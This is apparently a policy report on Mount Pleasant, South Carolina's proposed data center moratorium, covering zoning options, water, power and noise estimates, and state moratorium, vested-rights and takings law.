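A developer might see the moratorium as a sign of hostility, but Mayor Haynie's public statement that hyperscale data centers are not coming is a clearer sign, and it has no expiration date. Haynie has welcomed other investment. In an announcement from the South Carolina Governor's Office, he praised an AVM Group project for its "quality jobs," private investment, and attention to design and the environment. The plan included a walking trail and pocket park. An investor who read both statements would conclude that the town is selective, and a 120-day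 pause would only confirm that.

The bigger doubt is whether the pause would stay short. The AI Now Institute, which favors moratoriums, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to hear about the issue and take part. Charlotte began with 150 days and then extended its pause by almost a year. The argument that a pause does little harm is convincing if the pause lasts 120 days and the ordinance defines data centers narrowly. The argument gets weaker with every extension, particularly if the ordinance also holds up ordinary server rooms.

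The objections weaken the case for a moratorium but don't defeat it. The strongest is that the council could have adopted an interim rule instead. A moratorium is still defensible if the town uses the time to write standards, because time to write them is the one thing a quick rule would not have given it.

### What permanent rules could look like

Searches found no draft of permanent rules from the Planning Committee, and no report of which options its members prefer.

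Leland is a useful model because its situation was similar. The growing coastal town had received no data center proposals when it adopted rules in March 2026. Ben Andrea, its planning and inspections director, said staff began the work after following disputes in other towns such as Matthews, North Carolina, where a developer withdrew plans for a data center on about 120 acres of residential land. The table compares Leland's rules, as Dill describes them, with the current town code for Mount Pleasant's two likely districts.

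| Subject | Leland | Mount Pleasant, light industrial and economic development districts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One district, found only in the Leland Innovation Park | Either district, for some facilities |
| Approval | Planning board review and a council vote, with public hearings | Design review by the board, or by staff in some cases |
| Distance | 500 feet from homes, schools and parks | Normally 25 feet from the rear lot line and 15 from the sides, plus any planted buffer |
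| Noise | 60 decibels at the property line | No data center standard found |
| Water | Closed-loop system | No data center standard found |
| Energy | At least 60% from on-site renewables or renewable power contracts | No data center standard found |

#### Location and approval

Restricting data centers to one district is the simplest of these rules to copy. Mount Pleasant could remove them from the economic development district and keep them in the light industrial district, or the reverse. Colleton County, southwest of Charleston, similarly changed its zoning in September 2026 to allow data centers farther north in the county, according to WTMA's *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north* (2026). Prince William County, Virginia, marks eligible areas with an overlay district, a set of extra rules added to the ordinary zoning.

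Leland's approval process would take more adapting because its council votes on each project. If Mount Pleasant required a special exception for data centers, the public hearing would return, but the Board of Zoning Appeals would make the decision, not the council. To keep the final say, the council could instead require a planned development district, a form of zoning for a particular project that the council itself approves. A special exception is more predictable, since an applicant who meets the written conditions can expect approval. Loudoun County, after years of welcoming data centers, now requires a special exception for them in most of its industrial districts.

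Shallotte, by contrast, allows data centers by right in its heavy industrial district and relies on fixed requirements, including a 1,000-foot buffer from residential land and an emergency response plan. It also bans them from designated flood hazard areas, a rule worth considering in a low-lying coastal town.

#### Buffers and size caps

In Mount Pleasant, Leland's 500-foot buffer would require a large lot even for a small data center. If a single-story, square building stood in the middle of a square lot with houses along every side, the 40,000-square-foot edge facility would need about 33 acres and the 165,000-square-foot colocation building about 45. The larger building would have four times the floor area but need only about a third more land. These are upper estimates because a real site would rarely have homes on all sides, but land needs would still grow much more slowly than floor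 area whenever the buffer is wide compared with the building.

A flat buffer would therefore most restrict the small facilities the town says it wants to spare. It could rule out a modest server hall in an existing office park while still allowing a company with a large tract to build a campus. Mount Pleasant could avoid this by increasing the required distance with the building's size or electrical load.

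A size cap is more direct. A cap as low as Groton, Connecticut's 12,500 square feet would exclude both Charlotte examples and REBIC's facility in an office building. As with a size threshold in the moratorium, the town would have to decide how to measure a project built in phases.

#### Operating standards

The noise, water and energy rules instead regulate how a data center runs after it opens. A 60-decibel limit, which Andrea compared to the sound of a conversation, applies equally to a small site and a campus, and the developer can choose the equipment or distance to meet it. It limits the noise directly, while a buffer only makes complaints less likely. But the limit is harder to enforce than a buffer, because the town can check a building's distance from a house once, on the plans, but has to keep measuring noise for as long as the machines run.

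A sensible set of rules for Mount Pleasant might confine larger data centers to one district, require a hearing for them, and apply a noise limit to data centers of every size. Small server rooms that support another business could still be allowed by right. These rules would achieve most of what Leland's did without the buffer, which would come close to a ban given Mount Pleasant's geography.

### How the town has limited growth before

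Mount Pleasant has used a temporary measure to restrain development before, on a much larger scale. In January 2019 the council created a building permit allocation system that was to last about five years. *An Ordinance to Extend the Building Permit Allocation System* lists the reasons as traffic, crowded schools and average population growth of 3.54 percent a year from 2012 to 2017. To hold growth to about 2.1 percent, the system provides permits for 600 new homes a year, not counting some affordable housing and two large developments with their own agreements. The extension added another five years.

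The quota would not slow a data center because it limits only residential permits. The ordinance explains that choice by attributing the harmful effects of growth primarily to housing. But a data center can put a heavy load on utilities while adding almost no residents, pupils or cars.

The quota also differs from a moratorium because it slows building instead of stopping it. A 2025 moratorium on subdivisions in the town's historic districts would be a closer precedent, but searches found neither the ordinance nor a news report giving its terms. The council has extended a temporary limit before, renewing the allocation system when its first five years were running out.

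## Water, electricity and noise

The concerns about water, electricity and noise that the Charleston City Paper reported all come from the need to remove the servers' heat from the building. Evaporating water removes heat with relatively little electricity. Fans and chillers can remove it with hardly any water, but they use more electricity and often make more noise. A rule that reduces one of these burdens can therefore increase the others.

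The amount of water and electricity a data center uses depends heavily on its size. Facilities like Charlotte's 3 MW edge site and 12 MW colocation building might fit in Mount Pleasant, but one like Charlotte's 400 MW campus probably would not.

### Water

#### How cooling uses water

In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles through moving air. Some of it evaporates, carrying heat away, and pumps return the rest, now cooler, to the building. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator also drains some of it and adds fresh water. Han, Li and colleagues estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) that American data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw. Other customers of public water systems consume about 12 percent and return the rest.

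A closed-loop system circulates the same fluid through sealed pipes between the servers and outdoor equipment. If fans cool the pipes with dry air, the system loses very little water. But dry air removes heat less effectively than evaporation, especially on hot afternoons, so the fans and chillers work harder.

Cooling without evaporating water takes more electricity, but estimates of how much more vary. Han and colleagues cite a new campus in Louisiana where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks. Google puts the reduction at roughly 10 percent in some regions, according to WaterWorld's *Google expands water stewardship efforts as data center growth increases pressure*. The Louisiana figure applies to the hottest hours, which probably explains much of the difference. At the Louisiana rate, a site that needed 12 MW at the summer peak with evaporative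 cooling would need 16 to 18 MW without it.

The term "closed-loop" can also mislead in an ordinance, because a sealed loop inside the building can pass its heat to an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water. If Mount Pleasant copied Leland's closed-loop requirement, it would need to limit the outdoor equipment too, or cap the site's water use.

#### What a site would need

Evaporating one liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center cooled only by evaporation would therefore lose about 1.5 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour it used. The table applies that rate to a full day at full load, then adds the drained water, using the 75 percent figure. The last column compares the total with the town's average demand, which Clum, the general manager of Mount Pleasant Waterworks, put at 10 to 12 million gallons a day.

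| Site | Gallons evaporated per day | Gallons withdrawn per day | Share of the town's average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 29,000 | 38,000 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 12 MW | 114,000 | 152,000 | 1.3–1.5% |
| 400 MW | 3.8 million | 5.1 million | 42–51% |

These figures are close to the worst case, and many sites would use far less. The *Data Center Planning Guide* (2026) from the Monroe County Planning Commission in Pennsylvania estimates that data centers of 1 to 10 MW use hundreds to thousands of gallons a day, and says the cooling technology makes an extreme difference. In Utah, the Provo Planning Commission considered a closed-loop data center of 132,000 square feet, about four-fifths the size of Charlotte's colocation building. The applicant offered to limit its water use to 4.38 million gallons a year, or 12,000 gallons a day.

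An annual average can hide the days of highest water use, which matter most to a utility. Some data centers evaporate water only in hot weather, and Han and colleagues found that use on the busiest day is often six times the daily average and sometimes more than ten times. If the 12 MW site used its worst-case 152,000 gallons on the hottest day, and that was six times its daily average, it would average only about 25,000 gallons a day over the year, or a third of a liter per kilowatt-hour. The utility would still need enough pipes and treatment capacity for 152,000 gallons a day. Mount Pleasant should therefore ask an applicant for the peak daily figure as well as the annual one.

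#### Where the town's water comes from

Mount Pleasant Waterworks pumps groundwater, which it treats by reverse osmosis, and buys treated surface water from Charleston's water utility. In 2021, about 60 percent of its drinking water came from Charleston through two pipes, according to the Associated Press (2021). The two utilities were planning a third pipe, costing $8.5 million, mainly to meet peak demand and provide a backup.

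The town's wells and treatment plants could handle about 7 million gallons a day in 2012, according to USGS's *Simulation of Groundwater Flow in the Charleston Aquifer near Mount Pleasant, SC*. The legal limit is 2.4 billion gallons a year, an average of 6.6 million a day, which the utility agreed to after signs that pumping was depleting the aquifer. The utility's general manager at the time, Clay Duffie, expected the state to seek further cuts.

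If the utility still buys 60 percent of its water, its wells supply 4 to 4.8 million gallons a day. That leaves a margin of roughly 2 million gallons a day under the 2021 cap. A 12 MW site would use less than a tenth of that margin in the worst case, while a 400 MW campus would need two to three times the full margin.

The Charleston supply has more spare capacity. Charleston Water System's *Quick Facts* (2023) lists average treatment of 64 million gallons a day against a permitted capacity of 115.4 million. On its record day, the utility treated 105.5 million gallons, which left about 10 million to spare. The campus could use half of that, and the 12 MW site would use about 1.5 percent of it.

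More wells would be a poor long-term answer. In USGS simulations, groundwater levels near Mount Pleasant fell further by 2050 under all six pumping scenarios. The deep aquifers refill slowly because their water enters far inland. According to the *Trident Capacity Use Area 2022 Groundwater Evaluation Report* (Kemmer, 2022), the water takes at least a few years, and sometimes tens of thousands, to reach the aquifers under the Charleston area. Tides make most of Charleston County's rivers too salty to use instead.

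A data center with its own well might also need a state permit. South Carolina DHEC (2017), the state's environmental regulator at the time, required one for anyone in the county who pumped 3 million gallons or more in a month. The 12 MW site would use about 4.6 million gallons in a worst-case month, which is over the threshold, but the 3 MW site would stay well below it.

Drought has added to the pressure. September 2025 to March 2026 was the driest such period in the state's 131-year record, according to *Water Reuse* (Deepe and Kilgore, 2026), a presentation by staff of Mount Pleasant Waterworks and a neighboring utility. But a modest data center would still use little water by local standards. Golf courses in Charleston County pumped 442 million gallons of groundwater in 2021, according to Kemmer. The 12 MW site would use about an eighth as much, even if its water use were at its worst-case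 level every day of the year.

#### Google's campus in Berkeley County

Google's hyperscale campus in neighboring Berkeley County, which has the same climate, drew 999.5 million gallons of water in 2025, according to figures that Cardinal News (2026) took from Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). That averages 2.7 million gallons a day, about a quarter of what Mount Pleasant uses. Government Technology's *South Carolina Considers Water Needs of Thirsty Data Centers* reports that the campus withdrew 853.8 million gallons in 2024, so its use grew by 17 percent.

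Little of this water returns to the system. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure strategy and sustainability, told state senators that the company's operations in South Carolina consumed about 776 million gallons in 2024, according to Citizen Portal's *Google official says Charleston-area data center used about 776 million gallons*. That is about 91 percent of the Berkeley County withdrawal. The article is a machine-written summary of the hearing, so some details may be inaccurate.

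The campus and the town partly depend on the same water supply. Google buys treated surface water from Berkeley County's utility. In 2019 that utility signed an agreement for 5 million gallons a day from Charleston Water System, which also supplies Mount Pleasant. A Google spokesperson told the trade publication DCD that some of that water would go to the data center.

Google can also pump from the deep aquifer that Mount Pleasant's wells use. Its original permit allowed 183 million gallons a year. According to the Coastal Conservation League's *Google Groundwater Permit*, the company applied in 2016 to triple that to 549 million, withdrew the request after public opposition and tried again in February 2019. State regulators approved the second request that October. At the time, they were proposing to make Mount Pleasant Waterworks cut its groundwater use by 57 percent.

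The League, an environmental group that opposed the permit, reached an agreement with Google in December 2019. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Google agrees to limit groundwater use from S.C. aquifer* (2019), the company may pump groundwater only to maintain its well or when other supplies run out. It must also look for alternative sources and report its groundwater use every quarter. Google seems to have complied, since Townsend put its annual use at generally less than 11 percent of the permitted amount, or about 60 million gallons. But the agreement allows pumping at times of peak demand, typically hot summer days, when Mount Pleasant is also likely to need the most water.

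A moratorium in Mount Pleasant does not affect the Google campus or any other large data center outside town limits that shares the town's water sources. State oversight was also limited. Government Technology reported in February 2026 that local utilities told regulators how much water they drew but not how much they supplied to large customers, and that the state did not track how many data centers it had.

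#### What the town can require

Mount Pleasant Waterworks has its own commissioners, so the town council cannot decide how the utility prices or allocates water, but it can set conditions through zoning. A cap on water use like Provo's would be easy to check against the meter, and the operator could choose how to meet it. A daily limit would protect the system better than an annual one, because a site could stay within an annual cap and still draw heavily during a heat wave.

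Reclaimed wastewater could also replace drinking water in cooling towers. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, have used 736 million gallons of it, according to Deepe and Kilgore. In 2020 an engineering firm showed in laboratory-scale tests that it could treat Mount Pleasant's wastewater to drinking standards. The proposed next step, a pilot plant, would handle only about 43,000 to 58,000 gallons a day, roughly the 3 MW site's worst-case demand. Cooling doesn't need drinking-quality water, so a simpler treatment plant might be enough, but the town would still need pipes to carry the water to the site.

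### Electricity

Running constantly at full load, a 3 MW site would use 26,280 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year, a 12 MW site 105,120 MWh, and the 400 MW campus about 3.5 million MWh. A home in South Carolina uses roughly 13 MWh a year, more than the national average, partly because of air conditioning and electric heating. At that rate, the 3 MW site would use the same amount of electricity as about 2,000 homes, the 12 MW site about 8,100 homes, and the campus about 270,000 homes.

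These totals don't show whether the electricity supply would suffer, which depends partly on the equipment near the site and partly on the power plants and transmission lines that serve the whole region.

#### Local capacity

A utility has to deliver the power through a particular substation and set of lines. Existing lines can often carry three megawatts, which is comparable to the load of a large hospital. Twelve megawatts can take up most or all of an ordinary distribution line, so a site using that much might need its own lines or a larger transformer. A 400 MW campus would need a connection to the high-voltage transmission system and at least one substation of its own.

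The town's two electricity suppliers, Dominion Energy South Carolina and Berkeley Electric Cooperative, would have to study each proposed location, because spare capacity may differ between substations. The council can require an applicant to submit the results. As with water, demand matters most on the hottest afternoons, when air conditioners are also running and a dry-cooled site would draw its extra power.

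#### Who pays for plants and lines

A developer normally pays much of the cost of equipment that serves only its own site. Power plants and major transmission lines serve everyone on a utility's system, so the utility recovers their cost through all customers' rates. If the utility has to build a plant because of new data centers, how much households pay depends on how it divides the cost among its customers.

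Households and other customers could also have to pay for capacity that nobody needs, which utilities call a stranded cost. A power plant takes decades to pay off, and a data center might close or use less power than its owner forecast. At a hearing on S.902, a state data center bill, AARP volunteer John Roof urged lawmakers to require collateral covering several years, according to Citizen Portal. Townsend said Google's contracts already cover the generation and transmission costs it causes.

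Both could be right. A company can pay the full cost of its service while it operates, and other customers could still have to cover remaining costs if it leaves early. Utilities can reduce that risk with long contracts, minimum monthly charges and exit fees, but they usually reserve such terms for very large loads, so a 12 MW site might not face them.

Two bills before the legislature in February 2026 would have given the state more control over where data centers are built. They would have required new data centers to get a state permit, Government Technology reported. Senator Tom Davis wanted the Department of Environmental Services to issue it, while Senator Luke Rankin proposed the Public Service Commission, which regulates investor-owned utilities.

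A town has no say in how these costs are divided. The Public Service Commission sets Dominion's rates, and Berkeley Electric's own board sets the cooperative's. A large gas-fired plant produces around 1,000 MW, so a 12 MW site would use about 1 percent of its output. Hyperscale campuses are much more likely to force a utility to build a new plant, and their effect on rates extends beyond town limits. Even with a local moratorium, Mount Pleasant residents could pay for a plant that serves a campus two counties away.

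The council can, however, use zoning to prohibit power plants in the town or limit their size. Some data center operators now build their own plants, usually gas-fired, because the grid cannot supply them soon enough, as Han and colleagues note. Without such limits, the town could approve a building for servers and later find that the owner also wants to run turbines or engines next to it all day.

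### Noise

#### Fans and generators

Most of a data center's everyday noise comes from cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Large fans make a steady rushing sound, often with a hum at one pitch, and chillers add compressor noise. The noise continues through the night, when traffic no longer masks it. It tends to be loudest in hot weather, when the equipment works hardest.

Backup generators are louder but run less often. A 12 MW site would need perhaps five or six large diesel units to carry its full load, plus a spare. Operators commonly test each one about once a month, often for about half an hour. A hurricane could realistically cause a long outage in this coastal town. The generators could then run for days, and neighbors without power might have their windows open.

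#### How distance reduces noise

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so two identical fans together are 3 decibels louder than one, and four are 6 decibels louder. Most people hear an increase of 10 decibels as about twice as loud. In open air, the sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The sound from a long row of fans falls more slowly at first, by about 3 decibels per doubling.

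If two sites use the same kind of equipment, the one with four times the capacity is about 6 decibels louder, and doubling the distance from it cancels the difference. If the cooling equipment at a 3 MW site produces 65 decibels at 50 feet, it would produce about 59 at 100 feet, just under Leland's property-line limit of 60. The noise from a 12 MW site would fall to that level at 200 feet, and from a 400 MW campus at about 1,150 feet.

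So an edge site 100 feet from a bedroom could be as loud there as a hyperscale campus more than a fifth of a mile away. The starting figure is assumed, and walls, trees and wind would change the result. But noise falls much less with the size of the site than water or electricity use does. The campus uses 133 times as much power as the edge site, but would be equally loud at only about 12 times the distance.

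Mount Pleasant's normal setbacks in the two districts are much shorter than any of these distances. With equipment 25 feet from the rear lot line, the 3 MW site in the example would produce about 71 decibels at that line, 11 above Leland's limit. Sound walls could provide some of the needed reduction, and so could larger, slower fans, since halving a fan's speed cuts its noise by around 15 decibels. Both are much easier to include in the original design than to add later.

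#### What the town can limit

The council has more control over noise than over water or electricity, because it can regulate noise without a utility's cooperation. But a general noise ordinance may not be enough. If it prohibits only "unreasonable" noise, an officer has to judge whether a constant hum qualifies. A decibel limit is clearer, but it has to specify where staff measure the sound and whether a lower limit applies at night. Many local codes also exempt emergency equipment, and the drafters would need to decide whether such an exemption covers routine generator tests.

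Most noise ordinances use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because human hearing is less sensitive to it. A deep hum that carries through walls can therefore bother a neighbor even when the meter reading is within the legal limit. The town could add a separate limit for low frequencies.

An applicant could submit a sound study before approval and pay for new measurements once the equipment is running. In Provo, the developer accepted responsibility for any soundproofing needed to keep the site within an agreed noise level. Mount Pleasant could add the same requirement to its rules and restrict generator tests to weekday business hours.

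A closed-loop requirement would make noise limits harder to meet because a dry-cooled site usually needs more or faster fans than one that evaporates water. If the council adopted both a water cap and a noise limit, a developer might need a larger lot or more expensive equipment to comply. Staff should therefore test both limits together before recommending them.

### Which concerns depend on size

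At 3 MW, only noise would clearly justify special rules. The site would use less than half a percent of the town's water even in the worst case, and its electrical load would be ordinary for a large building. At 12 MW, noise is still the main concern, but the local electrical equipment and peak water demand should be checked before approval. Neither is likely to justify prohibiting a data center of that size everywhere in town.

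Water supply and the cost of new power plants become serious problems mainly with hyperscale data centers. If the council wrote rules only for sites of that size, it would address the least likely type of project and overlook the noise from a small data center next to someone's house.

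## The legal power to pause applications and its use in South Carolina

A South Carolina town can probably pause data center applications for 120 days, but no state statute found for this report expressly grants that power. The town has to rely on its general authority, and a city lost the leading appellate case on moratoriums.

### Where the power comes from

The state constitution and municipal code give towns home rule, the authority to pass ordinances for health, order and general welfare that don't conflict with state law. The General Assembly grants the more specific power to zone, now through the planning act of 1994 (Municipal Association of South Carolina, 2018).

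The planning act lists zoning techniques such as overlay zones and planned development districts. It does not list moratoriums, but it also allows "any other zoning and planning techniques," and leaving a technique off the list does not put it beyond a town's power. A town would argue that a temporary pause is one of these other techniques.

The South Carolina Legislature included water supply among the act's purposes for zoning but did not mention electricity or noise. A council can still act on "other public requirements" or on general public welfare, but it has to specify which concerns it means, so Mount Pleasant's ordinance should name all three of its reasons.

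The main obstacle is *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney*, a 1993 decision by the South Carolina Court of Appeals. Tessa Simpkins had built two duplexes in Gaffney and wanted to build a third. In October 1989 the city council passed a motion that stopped permits for duplexes and other multifamily housing until the city completed a land-use survey, which had no deadline. The city refused Simpkins a permit that December. The court upheld an order requiring the city to issue the permit and made the city pay Simpkins's attorney fees.

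The Municipal Association of South Carolina reads *Simpkins* mainly as requiring a council to suspend a zoning ordinance by passing another ordinance, not by a simple motion. Mount Pleasant is using an ordinance, so it meets that requirement. But the court also gave a broader reason, that "the city council did not possess the power to suspend the ordinance temporarily." A developer could cite that statement against any moratorium, including one passed by ordinance.

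The town would have a good answer to that ruling because the court was applying older zoning statutes, which had no clause as open-ended as the one in the 1994 act. The court also deleted a paragraph of its opinion when it denied the city's request for a rehearing. It did so in light of *Williams v. Town of Hilton Head Island*, in which the state Supreme Court had interpreted home rule broadly that same year. And in 1996 the legislature passed a law based on the assumption that towns can impose moratoriums.

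### The state's one moratorium statute

That law, from the South Carolina General Assembly (1996), is two sentences long. A town or county must give two weeks' notice in a newspaper before it imposes a moratorium on a construction project that already has a permit. No moratorium can take effect without at least two readings "a week apart."

The second sentence requires slightly more time between readings than the general six-day rule for town ordinances. Mount Pleasant's regular monthly meetings are far enough apart to satisfy both rules, but a special meeting six days after the first reading would satisfy only the general one. The sentence also seems to rule out a moratorium by emergency ordinance, since a council passes those without readings.

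The statute sets no maximum length for a moratorium and requires neither a hearing nor a statement of reasons. According to the Municipal Association, the state's courts have never set criteria for a valid moratorium. The association borrows a test from a Minnesota case, under which the government must use the pause to research and make changes to its zoning or comprehensive plan, limit how long the pause lasts, and start work promptly. Practitioners generally presume that six months is reasonable.

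Mount Pleasant's 120-day moratorium is well within that. Its purpose is a little more open to challenge. The town's reported reason, to study data centers and decide on restrictions, fits the test. Mayor Will Haynie's remark that the moratorium would make sure hyperscale data centers never come fits less well, and a developer's lawyer would quote it because it sounds like the town had already decided.

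Whether a moratorium needs a public hearing is unsettled. The Municipal Association thinks state law probably doesn't require one, but skipping the hearing weakens the town's position against anyone who applies before the final vote.

#### How North Carolina differs

North Carolina has settled most of these questions by statute. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Moratoria*, a section of the state's planning law, local governments can temporarily suspend development approvals, but not for the purpose of writing rules for residential uses. A moratorium of 61 days or more needs the same notice and hearing as other development rules. The ordinance must explain the problem, the alternatives the council considered and why they were inadequate. It must also identify the approvals it suspends, justify its end date and include a schedule of the work planned during the moratorium.

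The statute protects some applicants earlier than South Carolina does. It exempts a developer if the government has accepted their application for a special use permit as complete, even if it has not approved the permit. The government can renew a moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable steps it promised and new facts justify more time. Anyone the moratorium harms can ask for an expedited court hearing, where the government must show that it followed the required procedure.

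A draft ordinance in the Town of Boone's *Town Council Special Meeting* (2026) packet shows that these statements are not hard to write. The North Carolina town's council asked for a one-year moratorium on February 25, and staff had a draft ready for a hearing on March 23. Staff wrote that Boone had considered relying on its existing rules, but that those rules did not adequately address data centers. Mount Pleasant does not have to make such findings, but they would take little work and provide evidence that its pause has a proper purpose.

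### Vested rights

A moratorium cannot stop a project that already has a vested right. Under the South Carolina General Assembly's *Vested Rights Act* (2004), an owner gains that right for two years when the local government approves a site-specific development plan that describes the type and intensity of the planned use with reasonable certainty. Later changes in zoning or land-use rules cannot "affect, prevent, or delay" the project without the owner's consent, and "delay" is the most relevant of these terms because a moratorium only delays projects.

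Filing an application creates no right under the act. If an approved plan still needs a variance or special exception, the approval creates no right until the owner obtains it. Mount Pleasant therefore has a reason to make data centers a special exception in its permanent rules, since a developer could not then secure a right through staff approval alone. Under the current code, a zoning permit or final design approval from staff can be enough to secure one.

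After two years, the owner can apply for annual extensions. The town must grant at least five unless it has amended its land development rules in a way that prohibits approval. A data center approved just before the pause could therefore stay protected for seven years, or for only two if the town adopted permanent rules that excluded it.

Even a vested project must comply with some later laws, including building, fire and electrical codes and other laws that protect public health and safety. The town can also use an overlay zone to add site plan requirements, as long as they don't change the allowed use or its intensity. It might be able to require a sound wall this way, though a noise limit strict enough to force the owner to install fewer servers would be easier to challenge.

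The 1996 moratorium statute seems to allow a town to halt even a permitted project after two weeks' notice. The Vested Rights Act is newer and more detailed, so a court would probably follow it where the two conflict. The notice rule would then matter mainly for projects that have a permit but no vested right.

### The pending ordinance rule

The pending ordinance rule limits developers' ability to avoid a coming restriction by applying before it passes. The rule comes from *Sherman v. Reavis* (1979), a South Carolina Supreme Court case about billboards in Charleston.

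Charleston had annexed an area called the Neck, which then had no city zoning. On August 12, 1977, the city advertised a public hearing on a zoning plan for the area. Five days later, its planning commission recommended a plan that would prohibit billboards on land belonging to Harold and Minnie Sherman. The Shermans applied for billboard permits on September 8. The council held the hearing and first reading on September 13 and adopted the ordinance on September 27.

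The Shermans lost, even though they had applied five days before the first reading. The court held that an ordinance is legally pending once the council has decided to take up "a particular scheme of rezoning" and has given public notice of hearings on it. A city can then refuse a permit for a use the ordinance would prohibit, provided the council later enacts the ordinance.

Under *Sherman*, the rule can apply before the council's first vote if the council has already advertised a hearing, and a first vote without an advertised hearing may not be enough. Local officials sometimes describe the rule more simply. In Blythewood Online's *Fairfield Council passes first reading on one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026), Carpenter, who explained the measure to council members, said the first vote meant that "nobody could slip in tomorrow and file a permit." That may well be right in Fairfield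 County.

In *Continental Southeastern Group v. City of Folly Beach* (1986), the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled against the city. A residents' association had given the city two draft ordinances, one of which would have blocked a large condominium project. The council voted against the proposals and never advertised a hearing. When the developer later applied for a permit to build an access road, the city refused, citing the pending ordinance rule. The court ordered the city to issue the permit because the council had never resolved to consider a particular scheme.

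So a general discussion of data centers at a Planning Committee meeting would not protect Mount Pleasant. The town needs a specific draft and an advertised hearing. A pending ordinance may remain pending for some time, though. The South Carolina Attorney General (1994) advised that no state law set a deadline for a county council to pass a pending ordinance, or required any step to keep it pending. That opinion concerned counties, but its reasoning, that a council is a continuing body without separate sessions, seems to apply to town councils too.

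The rule may not allow a town to enforce a moratorium before it passes, for two reasons. First, *Sherman* and *Folly Beach* both concerned proposed zoning that would permanently prohibit a use, whereas a moratorium only postpones a decision. Second, the *Sherman* court worded its holding for newly annexed land and stressed that the Shermans had no existing zoning to rely on. It distinguished earlier cases that protected owners who relied in good faith on the zoning in force when they applied. A data center developer in Mount Pleasant could argue that it relied on existing zoning in the same way, because the current code appears to allow some data centers.

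### One application, three filing dates

Suppose a developer wants to build a 3 MW edge site in Mount Pleasant's light industrial district, and the current code allows it with staff approval. Suppose also that the council passed the moratorium in two votes, on September 8 and October 13, 2026, and that it covers pending applications. No record confirms either vote, so the dates are only illustrative.

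If a developer filed an application on September 1, before the first reading, and staff gave final approval on October 1, the developer would have a vested right until October 1, 2028, and the moratorium could not delay the project. If the application was still under review on October 13, the developer would have no right under the Vested Rights Act, and the town could hold the application under the new ordinance. The town's case would be strongest if it had advertised a hearing on the moratorium before September 1, as Charleston did in *Sherman*, but no such notice has been found.

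If the developer filed on September 21, between the readings, the town's position would be better because the council would already have voted for a specific text and the developer could have known about it. But without an advertised hearing, the town still would not meet the second half of the *Sherman* test. Staff would also have to avoid approving the project before October 13, since approval would create a vested right no matter how late the developer applied. If the council rejected the moratorium at second reading, the town would have no pending ordinance to rely on and would have to process the application normally.

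If an application is filed on November 2, after adoption, the town can refuse it or hold it, whichever the ordinance provides. Which rules apply when the pause ends on February 10, 2027 depends on how far the permanent rules have progressed. If they are in force, they apply. If the council has advertised a hearing on a specific draft but has not finished voting, the pending ordinance rule should let the town refuse a project that conflicts with the draft. That would cover most of the four-week gap that could open if the second reading slipped to March 9. If the committee has only discussed the subject, *Folly Beach* suggests that the old rules apply.

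In each case, if the town refused a permit, the developer would probably ask a court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels officials to issue it. The applicants in *Sherman* and *Folly Beach* did this. A court might take longer than 120 days to decide, so many developers would find it simpler to wait.

The town could remove much of the uncertainty by advertising and holding a hearing on the moratorium, even if state law doesn't require one. If it has already passed the ordinance without one, it can still advertise a hearing on the permanent rules well before the pause expires.

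### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. One leading case, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), arose on the Isle of Palms, next to Mount Pleasant, where a state law prevented David Lucas from building on two lots he had bought for $975,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held that governments must generally compensate owners when a rule permanently removes all economic use of their land.

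A regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land at Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners there wanted the same automatic compensation rule to apply to temporary bans. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused. It reasoned that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends, so courts have to weigh the circumstances, including the length of the ban. The majority also worried that automatic compensation would make officials rush their plans or give up moratoriums, and that owners would then hurry to build before a plan was ready.

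The ruling still allows claims against moratoriums. The majority accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted almost six years of restrictions at Lake Tahoe and pointed out that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. His point applies to any moratorium that a council keeps renewing.

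South Carolina follows the same approach. In *Byrd v. City of Hartsville* (2005), the city delayed a rezoning for eleven months because it feared that development would cause a historic farm to lose its landmark status. By the time the city agreed to rezone, Phelix Byrd's buyer had lost the financing to develop the land, and the sale never closed. The South Carolina Supreme Court found no taking. It asked whether the delay ever became unreasonable, given the city's reasons and the economic effect on the owner, and noted that Byrd could farm the land throughout. Chief Justice Jean Toal dissented, arguing that the city had more than enough time to learn that its fear was unfounded.

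A 120-day pause lasts about a third as long as the delay in *Byrd* and an eighth as long as the Tahoe moratoriums. It also blocks only one use, so an owner could still run a warehouse or build offices. A takings claim would therefore be weak, even from a developer who lost a sale. The claim would become more plausible if the council extended the pause several times without producing a draft, because the delay would be harder to justify.

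### Other pauses in South Carolina

Several South Carolina counties took up data center moratoriums in 2026. A county ordinance needs three readings, one more than a town's, but news reports often announce a pause after the first. In June, *Chester County approves temporary moratorium for data center projects* (Lee, 2026) reported that the council had approved a six-month pause. South Carolina Public Radio (2026) made clear, in *Chester County Council approves first reading to pause future data center applications*, that this was only the first reading. The council held its final vote on July 20.

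| County | Length | Vote | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 9 months | Council support in a first vote in June; count not found | Unfinished research on data center rules, with the QTS campus under construction | No report found of the final vote scheduled for July 13 |
| Chester | 6 months | Unanimous final vote on July 20 | Wish for expert and public input after adopting its first rules | Adopted; ends about January 20, 2027, if it began on passage |
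| Colleton | 6 months | First reading passed by May 10; count not found | Proposed data center on more than 800 acres, and a lawsuit | No report of a final vote found |
| Clarendon | 6 months | Adopted by October 6; count not found | No specific trigger found | Adopted; ends by early April 2027 if it began on passage |

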